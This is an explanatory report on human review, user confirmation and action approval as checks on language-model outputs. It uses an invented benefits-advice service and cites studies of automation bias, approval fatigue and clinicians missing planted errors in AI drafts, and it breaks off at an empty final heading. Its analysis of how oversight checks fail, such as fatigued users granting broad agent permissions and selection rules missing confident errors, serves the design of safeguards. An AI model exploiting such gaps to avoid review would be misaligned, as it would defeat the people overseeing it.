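# Human review and user confirmation as safeguards in products built on language models

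## Where a person can stand between a model's output and its effects

Human review and user confirmation are safeguards in products that run on language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text or images and produces text, such as an answer, a summary, a set of figures from a document, or a command for another program. In many products that output takes effect immediately, but designers can instead have a person review it first and decide whether it goes any further. Developers often call this a "human in the loop". The phrase covers several quite different jobs, which a single product can illustrate.

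In this invented example, a charity runs a benefits-advice service. A user photographs her payslip and asks whether she can get a housing supplement, which goes to people who earn less than £1,600 a month. A language model reads her income and the dates from the photograph, checks them against the rules and drafts an answer. If she wants to apply, the model can also work as an agent, which means it operates other software for her. It fills in the application on the benefits office's website and submits it.

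Suppose the payslip shows £1,500 for four weeks. The model records £1,500 a month and drafts a polite, well-organised letter telling the user that she is £100 under the limit and should apply. But a year has thirteen four-week periods, so her monthly pay is 1,500 × 13 ÷ 12, or £1,625, which is £25 over the limit. She also has a Saturday job that isn't in any document in the system.

### Five places for a check

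*User confirmation* comes earliest. The service shows the end user what the model extracted or understood, and she must accept or correct it before the service uses it. Unlike the model, she knows about the Saturday job and how often her employer pays her, though she probably does not know the benefit rules. Whether she catches a mistake depends a lot on the screen's wording. If it reads "Income: £1,500", she will likely accept it, because the figure matches her payslip and the screen leaves out the mistaken word, "monthly". If it reads "You earn £1,500 every calendar month, and this is your only job", she can object to both statements. Nothing has left the service yet, so a correction takes her a few seconds.

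In *review before release*, a staff member approves, edits or rejects each model output before anyone outside sees it. Here the reviewer is one of the charity's advisers. She knows the rules, has seen four-weekly payslips before, and can telephone the user if something looks odd, but she will not learn of the Saturday job unless she asks. The drafts reach her through a *review queue*, which lists the outputs waiting for a person's decision and keeps a record of those decisions. If the queue shows her only the letter, she can check its tone and its account of the rules, but not the income. In *Safety best practices*, its guidance for developers, OpenAI says that a person who reviews a summary of notes should have easy access to the original notes. By the same reasoning, the queue should show the adviser the payslip next to the letter. Until she presses "send", she can still change everything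 in the letter, and the only effect on the user is the wait.

*Selective review* sends only some outputs to a person. The service chooses them by risk, by low model confidence or at random, and sends out the rest unread. An adviser who receives a draft this way has the same knowledge and the same screen as before, so the difference depends on how the service selects cases. Suppose the charity sends her every case within £50 of the income limit, because close cases are harder to judge. The true figure of £1,625 falls inside that band, but the model's figure of £1,500 falls outside it. The model's error therefore keeps the case from her, and the letter goes straight to the user. The charity can then correct it only by writing again.

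*Action approval* belongs to agents. The user must allow a specific action, such as running a command or submitting a form, before it happens. She knows whether she wants to apply at all, and whether she wants to do it today, which the model can only infer. What she sees varies a good deal between products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a range that runs from a bare "Allow this action?" without any context, through the raw command on a single line, to previews of the exact changes to a file and outlines of a whole plan. A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), recommends a fuller screen:

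- a plain-language summary of the action
- a signal of how easily the user can undo it
- a choice between approving, rejecting and modifying
- an expandable explanation of why the agent wants to take the step
- a clear statement of what happens if the user does not respond, which should be that the agent waits

Even a good confirmation screen can leave out what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself. "Submit the housing supplement application" accurately describes what the agent is about to do, but doesn't show the income figure that went wrong three steps earlier. Programmers who use coding agents have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a short installation script. The command looks routine, but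 whoever approves it also authorises any code inside the script.

Whether the user can undo an approved action depends on the action. She may be able to withdraw an application the next morning, but if the benefits office has already paid her based on a wrong figure, it may demand the money back.

The last place is *checking a sample after release*. A staff member compares some of the answers that have already gone out with the source documents. She may know more than any earlier checker, because by then the benefits office may have decided the claim or the user may have complained. She can also see the whole record: the photograph, the extracted figures, the user's confirmation and the letter. She cannot prevent an error that has already gone out, but she can write to the user in the hope of reaching them before they submit the application. Later users benefit more, because if the sample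 turns up three misread four-weekly payslips, the charity knows what to fix.

A service can combine these checks, but few would want all of them on every case. Aalto University's course material *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation* lists four questions for deciding how much supervision a step needs: how serious the consequences of a wrong answer or action would be, whether someone could reverse it, whether the task calls for expert judgement or accountability, and whether the output affects a person's rights, access, safety or important opportunities. Advice about a housing supplement calls for close supervision on at least three of these grounds. None of them justifies close supervision for reformatting the adviser's notes, and having a person approve each reformatting would mostly waste her time.

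### Why language models invite such checks

Banks and public offices checked computer output long before language models existed. The way language models go wrong strengthens the case for checking.

A language model writes up a misread figure in the same clear, polite prose as a correct one, often with supporting detail. Anthropic, which develops Claude, warns users in its consumer terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, that an answer can look right because it is so detailed and specific, and still be badly wrong. A human adviser who was unsure about the pay period might write a hesitant letter, and her supervisor would notice the hesitation. The wording of a model's letter is a much poorer guide to whether its figures are right.

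A language model's errors are also hard to predict. If a conventional program confused four-weekly with monthly pay, it would do so on every four-weekly payslip, and one test would expose the error. A language model may read most of these payslips correctly but fail on one with an unusual layout or a fold visible in the photograph. OpenAI therefore advises developers to try a wide range of inputs and look for cases where performance drops. This finds many of them, but a service that accepts photographs from the public will keep receiving payslips unlike any in the test set.

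The errors also appear in otherwise good output. The letter about the housing supplement may describe the rules correctly, list the right documents and give the right address, but contain one wrong number. Rejecting the whole letter would waste useful work, and an automatic filter for offensive or off-topic text would miss the error. Somebody has to find the wrong number by comparing the letter with a source outside it.

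### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Putting a person in front of an output does not guarantee that she examines it. Two tendencies get in the way.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in work on how aviation crews use automated systems and later documented it in medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, the adviser approves the letter even though she has the payslip open, with "four weeks" printed on it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt her to.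 For example, the adviser never asks about other jobs because the draft does not mention them. Errors of omission are harder to design against because there is nothing on the screen to mark as wrong.

None of the studies identified in *Augmentation or erosion?* had directly tested whether fluent text makes automation bias worse. The paper calls the concern plausible because assured language can convey more confidence than the output deserves.

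*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval requests. A user who has pressed "allow" forty times in an afternoon without a problem stops reading the requests. Automation bias comes instead from trusting the model too readily, so it can affect even the first draft an adviser opens. A designer can reduce approval fatigue by asking for approval less often, but this would do little to reduce automation bias. The two can reinforce each other.

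Fatigue can also affect later actions, because some coding agents let the user choose between approving one action and granting a broader permission for the session or longer (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). A tired user has an obvious reason to choose the broader permission, which stops further requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, warns that when enforcement depends on repeatedly asking the user, tired users become more likely to ignore warnings or grant more than they should. A long run of approvals is therefore weak evidence that the user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes it as a possible sign of habit, fatigue or hurry.

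Staff reviewers also tire. Aalto University cautions that judging work done by other people or by a machine is slow and tiring, and that an organisation should plan for this if it automates the routine part of a job and leaves its staff only the judgements.

### Three purposes that are easy to confuse

The charity might have an adviser review the queue to stop errors, to make someone responsible for the answers, or to collect data on how well the model performs. A check that serves one of these purposes well can fail at the others.

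To stop errors, the adviser needs the source document, knowledge of the rules, enough time, and the power to change or reject the draft. If she lacks any of these, she will let more mistakes through.

Responsibility requires only that a named person with authority approved the letter and that the service kept a record of the approval. Aalto University distinguishes review, which checks quality, from approval, which preserves authority. An adviser who signs three hundred letters a day without opening a payslip has taken responsibility for all of them but has probably stopped very few errors. The firms that supply the models also have an interest in who is responsible. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI makes the business customer solely responsible for evaluating whether an output is accurate and appropriate for its use. That clause assigns responsibility between the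 two companies but does not ensure that anyone at the customer's office looks at the payslip. In some fields, the law also requires human oversight.

When the purpose of review is to collect data, the service has to record the adviser's decision and, ideally, the reason for it. Each recorded judgement of an output is a *label*, which the charity can later use to measure or improve the system. If an adviser spots the wrong income, deletes the draft and writes her own letter from her own email account, she protects the user, but the service records no label. Reviewing a sample of outputs after their release produces labels, but too late to protect the users in the sample.

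Discussions of human oversight often confuse assigning responsibility for a model's output with catching its errors. A company can point to its "approve" button to show who is answerable for the output, but it can only find out how many errors the button stops by measuring.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

In the autumn of 2026, both developers revised their conditions for using their models. The new rules are directly relevant to a benefits-advice service.

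The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* was announced on 8 October 2026 and took effect on 12 November, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Marks & Clerk. Anthropic lists eleven areas in which a recommendation about an individual counts as high-risk, including medicine, credit, housing, employment, legal advice and public benefits. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" every such recommendation before it reaches an individual who might rely on it, or before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. This report calls that review before release. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and the training or experience to evaluate it in that field, plus a licence where the law requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy of the result, and the individual must be told that AI played a part.

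The entry for public benefits covers determining a person's eligibility or the amount she receives. The charity only advises, but the list also includes telling an individual about her legal rights, so the letter about the housing supplement very probably needs an adviser's approval. A general page on how the supplement works does not, because Anthropic exempts information that nobody has applied to an individual's circumstances. Anthropic also exempts the application of a fixed rule where the model exercises no judgement about the person. The charity would have a weak case for this second exemption. It might argue that the model only copies out a number, which ordinary code then compares with £1,600, but deciding what period the £1,500 on the payslip covers is already a judgement.

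Wholly favourable decisions are another exception. Where the law permits, a benefits office may grant or continue a benefit on the model's recommendation without prior human review, but a partial award, a reduced amount or an award with conditions still needs a reviewer. The exception exists because a mistaken approval does the applicant little harm unless the office later reclaims the money. The human-review requirement has also become broader. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, an earlier revision that applied from September 2025, limited it to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. The requirement now depends on the subject of the recommendation, so it also covers an office that uses Claude internally to decide claims.

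OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The prohibition covers decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services, and the sensitive areas include essential government services. An agent that submitted the housing application with no human check would seem to break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers the letter, because advice may not count as an action. A separate clause bars tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Whether that clause covers benefits advice depends on local licensing law.

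OpenAI does not specify who must do the human review, what the reviewer should see, or whether they must be able to change the result. A user who approves her own benefits application might therefore satisfy OpenAI's rule, but she would satisfy Anthropic's only if she were qualified in benefits law. OpenAI's developer guidance goes further than its binding policy by recommending that a person review outputs before use "wherever possible", and it describes this review as especially critical in high-stakes fields and for code generation.

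## How much checking can achieve: error rates, selection and waiting time

Three numbers determine how many errors are left after a check. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong beforehand. Let *d* be the catch rate, the share of those wrong outputs that the checker stops or corrects. Let *f* be the false correction rate, the share of correct outputs that she rejects or makes worse. The errors she misses make up e(1 − d) of all outputs, and the correct outputs she spoils add (1 − e)f. The *residual error rate*, the share of outputs still wrong after checking, is therefore:

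e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the charity's model drafts 1,000 answers a day and 40 of them (4%) are wrong. If the advisers never spoil a correct answer (f = 0), at a catch rate of one third they stop about 13 of the 40 and let about 27 through. At a catch rate of 90%, they stop 36 and let four through.

### False corrections

In practice advisers do sometimes spoil a correct answer, and they have many more chances to do that than to catch an error, because 960 of the 1,000 answers are correct. A small f therefore changes the result a good deal:

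| False correction rate | Wrong answers left, catch rate one third | Wrong answers left, catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 4 |
| 0.5% | 31 | 9 |
| 1% | 36 | 14 |
| 2% | 46 | 23 |

With a catch rate of one third and a false correction rate of 2%, the advisers leave the charity with more wrong answers than the model produced. The check breaks even when the false correction rate f equals ed/(1 − e), where e is the model's error rate and d is the catch rate. Here that is 1.4%. If a better model cuts the error rate to 1%, the break-even point drops to about 0.3%, so a careless check with a false correction rate between those two figures goes from helping a little to doing harm.

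We can't safely assume that f is tiny. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors but also raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. At that rate, the charity's advisers would query 96 correct answers a day. However, a false alarm does not always lead to a false correction. An adviser who doubts a correct letter may look again and send it, or write a new letter that is also correct. Either way, the false alarm adds to the time the check takes but not to the residual error rate.

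### When a check is worth making

A check is worth making if the harm it prevents exceeds what it costs in reviewer time, delay and false corrections. Per output, the condition is:

e × d × H > c + w + (1 − e) × f × F

Here H is the average harm done by a wrong answer that goes out, c the cost of the reviewer's time, w the cost of the delay, and F the average harm of a false correction.

Invented prices show how this works. An adviser who costs £24 an hour and spends four minutes on each letter costs £1.60 a check. If the delay costs 20p a letter, and she spoils 1% of correct letters at an average cost of £20, which adds 19p, each check costs about £2 in total. If she catches a third of errors, she stops one error in every 75 letters, so checking is worthwhile only if a wrong letter does more than about £150 of harm. If she catches 90%, that threshold falls to about £55.

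The condition assumes that the model writes the draft. Whether the charity should use the model depends on how the cost of checking compares with the cost of doing the work by hand. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool can save money even when staff review everything, provided that checking is much cheaper than producing the work, as it is when the model copies fields out of a document. When the work is mostly judgement, a proper check costs nearly as much as making the decision, so the tool saves little or nothing.

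Reversibility affects H, the average harm. Suppose a wrong letter costs the charity £10 if somebody notices in time and sends a correction, but costs the user £800 if she claims the money, spends it and has to repay it. If the chance of noticing in time is 95%, the average harm is about £50, and at the prices above the check is not worth making even with a catch rate of 90%. If the chance is only 50%, the average harm is £405, and even the check with a catch rate of one third is easily worth making.

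An undo button cannot reverse every change an agent makes. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exactly restoring what an agent has changed. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the person or system acting must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the change, received it or acted on it. For example, a housing application fails the last requirement once the benefits office opens it. Restoring the old state can also do damage. In their file tests, putting back a saved copy erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's.

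They also gave draft labels to 536 tools that agents can call, and put 115 of them in the class that is hardest to undo. When one of the authors re-rated 148 of the tools with AI suggestions, about half of the new ratings matched the old ones, and most of the others moved the tool towards "harder to undo". *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) concludes that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand.

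### How long to spend on each check

The catch rate, treated so far as fixed, rises with the time the reviewer spends. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from the mathematics of search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find it. In Lijo's worked example, κ is 5 minutes, an error that the reviewer finds takes 10 minutes to fix, and one that escapes takes 600 minutes to clear up.

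A first minute of checking then has roughly a one in five chance of finding an error if there is one, and finding it saves 590 minutes. On average, that minute saves more time than it takes only if the error rate, e, is above 0.85%, the point at which e × 590 ÷ 5 equals 1. At the charity's 4%, the best check under these assumptions lasts just under eight minutes and catches 79% of errors.

In the same calculation, a reviewer who knows the true error rate keeps checking until the remaining risk has fallen to 0.85%, so she lets through the same share of errors whether the model gets 4% or 10% of its drafts wrong. A better model saves her time, but it doesn't reduce errors in the finished work until its own error rate falls below 0.85%. Lijo reports that this exact result fails with other detection curves. The calculation also assumes that repaired drafts are sound, which sets f to zero.

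The finding that misplaced trust makes work both faster and worse is more robust. If the true error rate is 4%, a reviewer who believes it is a tenth of that would not check at all. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people. When given an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The opposite mistake, checking a model that no longer needs it, does less harm, but stopping requires substantial evidence. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, the charity would need to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

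In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability near the threshold can change the best choice from doing the task by hand to delegating it, with or without a check.

### Selective review

If some answers are riskier than others, the charity can have its advisers check only those. Suppose the riskiest 20% of answers contain 70% of the errors. The advisers now read 200 answers a day, which contain 28 of the 40 errors. If closer attention raises their catch rate from one third to 60%, they stop about 17 errors a day, compared with 13 when they checked every answer. Even if they spend 12 minutes on each answer instead of four, the work takes 40 hours a day instead of 67. They also review only 172 correct answers instead of 960, so they have fewer chances to spoil one.

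The gain depends on how well the selection works. If the advisers catch 60% of the errors they see, the riskiest fifth must contain at least 56% of all errors to match the original check. A fifth chosen at random would contain only eight errors, and the advisers would catch about five.

The remaining 12 errors in this example are in the 800 answers that nobody reads, so the advisers can't catch them, however careful they are. Most of these errors look safe. If the charity selects answers for review by the model's confidence, the missed errors are those the model made with high confidence. If it selects by closeness to the income limit, they include cases like the misread four-weekly payslip, because a selection rule that relies on the model's output can repeat the model's mistakes.

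Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulates this problem for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. The errors there come from applicants and state agencies and not from a language model, but the choice of what to review is much the same. From October 2027, states whose payment error rate is 6% or more must pay part of the benefits themselves. The simulation compares three ways of choosing what staff double-check before the money goes out:

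- a statistical risk score picks the cases, and the reviewer searches each one for errors
- an AI system flags specific discrepancies, and the reviewer checks only those
- reviewers work through the flags in order of risk, and then search the riskiest cases without flags

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started with error rates of 6% or more, the risk score alone brought 25 below that threshold, the AI flags alone 19 and the combination 26. Where both the risk score and the combination succeeded, the risk score typically took about seven times as much review time. The flags failed in states such as Massachusetts because the AI could not detect enough of the errors to bring the rate below 6%. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI can spot a wage that a caseworker typed in wrongly, since the payslip is in the file, but not income from a job that the applicant never disclosed. The AI would miss the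 user's Saturday job for the same reason.

The simulation did not use a real AI system, and the cost advantage comes partly from its assumptions. It assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. When Chohlas-Wood varied the kinds of error that the AI could detect, the number of jurisdictions that flags alone could rescue ranged from 14 to all 27. Combined review still cost less than the risk score in most jurisdictions under every assumption tested.

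A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much selective review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%.

### Learning to defer

Machine learning researchers study selective review under the name *learning to defer*. The older approach, rejection learning, assigns a fixed penalty to passing a case to a person, so the program answers by itself whenever its confidence is above a set level. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) accounts for the expert's own mistakes. Its system has a *classifier* that predicts the answer and a *rejector* that assigns the case to the classifier or the expert. If all mistakes are equally serious and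 consulting the expert carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess.

Under this rule, the charity would not send a case to an adviser, even if the classifier were only 70% sure, if she would get such cases right only 60% of the time. It would send her a case the classifier was 90% sure of if she would get such cases right 95% of the time. If the rule also takes her time into account, she has to be enough more accurate than the classifier to justify spending it.

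Mozannar and Sontag show that applying the rule can fail if you train the classifier first, then estimate how reliable it and the expert are on each case and compare the two. Suppose the advisers handle ordinary wages perfectly but struggle with self-employed accounts. A simple classifier trained on all cases may end up mediocre at both. If it is trained together with the rejector, it can ignore wages, which will go to the advisers anyway, and specialise in self-employment. Their method adds deferral as one more possible output and trains everything at once, which requires past examples of the expert's decisions. A business that builds on somebody else's language model often can't retrain the model, but it can still learn when to defer.

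Later work drops some of the simplifications. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) divides fraud cases among several experts, each of whom can review only a limited number. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, add a review queue. They criticise the common practice of sending a post to a moderator whenever its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds, because this overloads moderators at busy times and underuses them at quiet ones. Their algorithm sends a post for review only if the expected loss from leaving it to the machine exceeds the delay it would impose on other posts, which the algorithm estimates from the number already waiting.

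*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to language models. One of its confidence measures is how often the model gives the same answer when asked a question several times. The system learns how accurate the model is at each confidence level, but only from the answers that experts review. If the first few answers reviewed at some level happen to be correct, a naive system stops sending answers from that level for review and never corrects its overestimate of their accuracy. The paper's algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until it has enough reviews. This helps with confidence levels that are unreliable overall, but not with the occasional wrong answer at a level that is nearly always right, because the best policy is to accept answers at that level without review.

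The paper also assumes that experts are never wrong. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that earlier methods treat human performance as constant. In their model, an expert's accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls as the expert handles more cases. Their system did better than methods that ignore fatigue, but they simulated the tired experts and tested the system on image classification.

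A simple protection for the charity is to review some of the "safe" answers at random, though this finds errors slowly. The 800 unselected answers contain 12 errors, or 1.5%. If the advisers read 20 of them a day and catch 60% of the errors they meet, they will find one every five or six days. That is far too few to protect users directly, but over a few months the advisers would see whether a particular kind of confident error keeps coming back.

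### Why two checks are rarely twice as good

The charity could ask the user to confirm her details and then have an adviser review the letter. Suppose each check catches a third of errors and misses two thirds. The two miss rates can be multiplied only if the checks fail independently, meaning that an error the user missed is no harder for the adviser to catch than any other. In that case, 4/9 of errors (2/3 × 2/3) would get past both checks, or about 18 of the 40.

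Two checkers usually catch fewer errors together than they would if their misses were independent. Suppose there are 40 errors. Half are visible on the screen, and each checker independently catches two thirds of those. Neither checker can see any trace of the other half. Each checker catches a third of all errors, but together they stop only about 18, and more checks of the same kind could never raise the total above 20. If both checkers catch exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing.

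In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Combining all the systems raised the total to 93, because their failures overlapped only partly. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake.

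Litvak did not measure false positives, which also add up across checks. If each of the charity's two checks turns 1% of correct answers into wrong ones, applying the residual-error formula twice gives 34 wrong answers a day instead of 18, even if the checks are fully independent.

The reviewer's mistakes can also depend on the model's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that the most dangerous situation is one in which people defer uncritically to wrong AI output, because the human check then fails exactly when the model does. The paper expects AI to be more useful as a second reader of human work, since a model's errors have little to do with lapses of human attention. A designer can make two checks more independent by basing them on different evidence. For example, the user can answer a question about other jobs, while the adviser compares the pay period with the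 payslip before she sees the model's figure.

### Why people miss rare errors

There are also fewer errors left to find in a second check, which may lower its catch rate. Psychologists have found that people searching for a target in images miss it more often when it rarely appears (the *low-prevalence effect*). Making the target rarer, with no other change to the task, has raised miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40%.

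*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which the target was present about half the time and searches in which it was present 1% to 30% of the time. The analysis examined whether people became worse at telling targets from everything else when targets were rare (lower *sensitivity*) or demanded more evidence before reporting one (a stricter *criterion*). Sensitivity did not change reliably, but the criterion became much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

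In the model, a stricter criterion lowers d and usually f as well. This is partly sensible when nearly every letter is correct, because an adviser who queries many letters will mostly query correct ones. A strict criterion becomes a problem when a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

The effect occurs in working radiologists as well as in students in laboratories. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. Radiologists had missed a much higher share of the same cancers during normal screening.

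Attempts to help people find rare targets have mostly had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by one research group, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known test cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

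Researchers also disagree to some extent about the cause, which matters for choosing a remedy. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. If they are right, shorter shifts might help more than planted errors. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. An adviser seldom gets such immediate feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect in a review queue. Comparing a letter with a payslip is also a different task from searching an image.

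Still, the catch rate may not stay the same as the model improves. Suppose the model's error rate falls from 4% to 1%, and the advisers' catch rate slips from a third to a fifth. Eight wrong answers a day get through, down from 27, so users are much better off. But the advisers stop two errors a day instead of 13, and each one they stop takes 500 reviews instead of 75.

### Waiting for a reviewer

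All of this assumes the charity has enough adviser time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that, at a minimum, the number of outputs multiplied by the time each review needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. A thousand letters a day at four minutes each need 67 hours of review. If the charity has only 40 hours, either 400 letters go out unread or each one gets less than two and a half minutes, and the catch rate falls either way.

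Having just enough time is not sufficient either, because letters do not arrive at even intervals. For a single reviewer, the standard formula is:

mean time in system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

"Time in system" covers both the wait and the review itself. An adviser who spends four minutes on each letter can review 15 an hour. If 12 letters arrive per hour, a letter takes 20 minutes on average to get through. At 14 an hour the average is one hour, and at 14.5 it is two hours. When three letters arrive together, the later ones wait, and an adviser this busy has little spare time to catch up. She can't recover the minutes she spent idle when no letters arrived. At 15 letters an hour or more, the formula no longer applies and the queue keeps growing.

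The formula assumes that letters arrive randomly and independently at a constant average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), that the queue can grow without limit, and that nobody gives up waiting. The result is a long-run average, and a queue running close to full capacity can take many working days to settle at it. A Monday-morning rush breaks the assumption of a constant rate and makes waits longer.

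The assumption about review times can be relaxed. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula in which the average wait before a review starts is:

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × mean review time

Here ρ is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy, and v measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). With 12 letters an hour, ρ is 0.8. Exponentially distributed review times have v = 1, which gives a wait of 16 minutes. Adding the four-minute review gives the same 20-minute total as before. If every review took exactly four minutes, the total would fall to 12 minutes. If a few very long cases pushed v to 3, the total would rise to 36 minutes, even though the average review still took four minutes.

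Errors that the check misses can create such long cases, because they come back as complaints and corrections. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, an AI-assisted task takes 0.85 hours of staff time on average, including later repairs, compared with an hour by hand. Yet tasks wait longer with AI than without it unless the team is already quite busy, because a few come back and take a great deal of time.

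Selective review can shorten the queue quickly. If the charity sends out 2.5 of its 14.5 letters an hour unread, the average time for the rest falls from two hours to 20 minutes. Reviewers under pressure may start skipping drafts on their own. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, as the queue grows, a rational reviewer requires a higher apparent risk before checking a draft and spends less time on each one she checks. In their example, risky drafts become more common, the extra work congests the queue, and the reviewer's threshold for checking a draft rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. She then passes a draft with a 25% chance of error without checking it, though she would have checked it when the queue was shorter.

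## Experiments with professionals who check drafts and advice

Catch rates are hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody knows how many errors the reviewer missed. Researchers therefore insert known mistakes, called *planted errors*, to see who notices them. Many of these studies have tested doctors. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Doctors also have the knowledge and authority a reviewer needs, so when they miss an error, a lack of expertise is unlikely to be the main reason.

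### Draft replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to deal with 18 messages of the kind that patients send through an online portal. Each message came with an AI draft, which the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

- a misspelt medication name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
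- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a general reply about stomach viruses, for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The third they caught matches the lower of the two rates assumed for the charity's advisers. The failures were spread almost evenly across the drafts. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal properly with each error, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Only one physician corrected all four errors.

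Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in, so an edit is weak evidence that the reviewer checked the facts.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians still said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the run of sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. They also mention workload and the habit of reading a plausible draft as confirmation of one's own view.

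The study did not compare these replies with ones that physicians wrote unaided. A busy doctor writing without a draft might also overlook the ketoacidosis or give last year's vaccination advice. The experiment therefore shows that review removed few errors, but not whether patients would have received better replies without the drafts.

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) did make that comparison, though it used GPT-4 in 2023, which newer models have long since overtaken. Six radiation oncologists first answered invented messages from cancer patients in their own words, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they would be willing to send them. The oncologists rated drafts for 100 messages, some of them twice, giving 156 ratings. In 11 of these (7.1%) the oncologist judged that the unedited draft carried a risk of severe harm, and in one a risk of death.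 Most of the harmful drafts got the urgency of the situation wrong, and fewer got the medical facts wrong.

The oncologists changed little when they edited the drafts. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited replies also resembled the drafts in content and differed clearly from what the oncologists wrote by themselves. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice but were less likely to include advice to come in for an examination. Chen and colleagues concluded that the doctors may have been adopting the model's assessment instead of using the model to express their own, as intended. The doctors also agreed with one another much more when they worked from drafts. That could be an improvement, since their unaided replies varied a great deal, but it would also happen if they all accepted the same mistake.

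Current drafts are better. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system wrote them. Drafts from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, averaged 2.95 out of 5. Drafts from two systems that the hospital ran itself, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians thought they would need much less editing. Cao and colleagues did not measure editing time or establish that the drafts were clinically safe. Reviewers also have little reason to search for errors in a draft that looks as if it needs no editing.

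### Wrong advice for trained doctors

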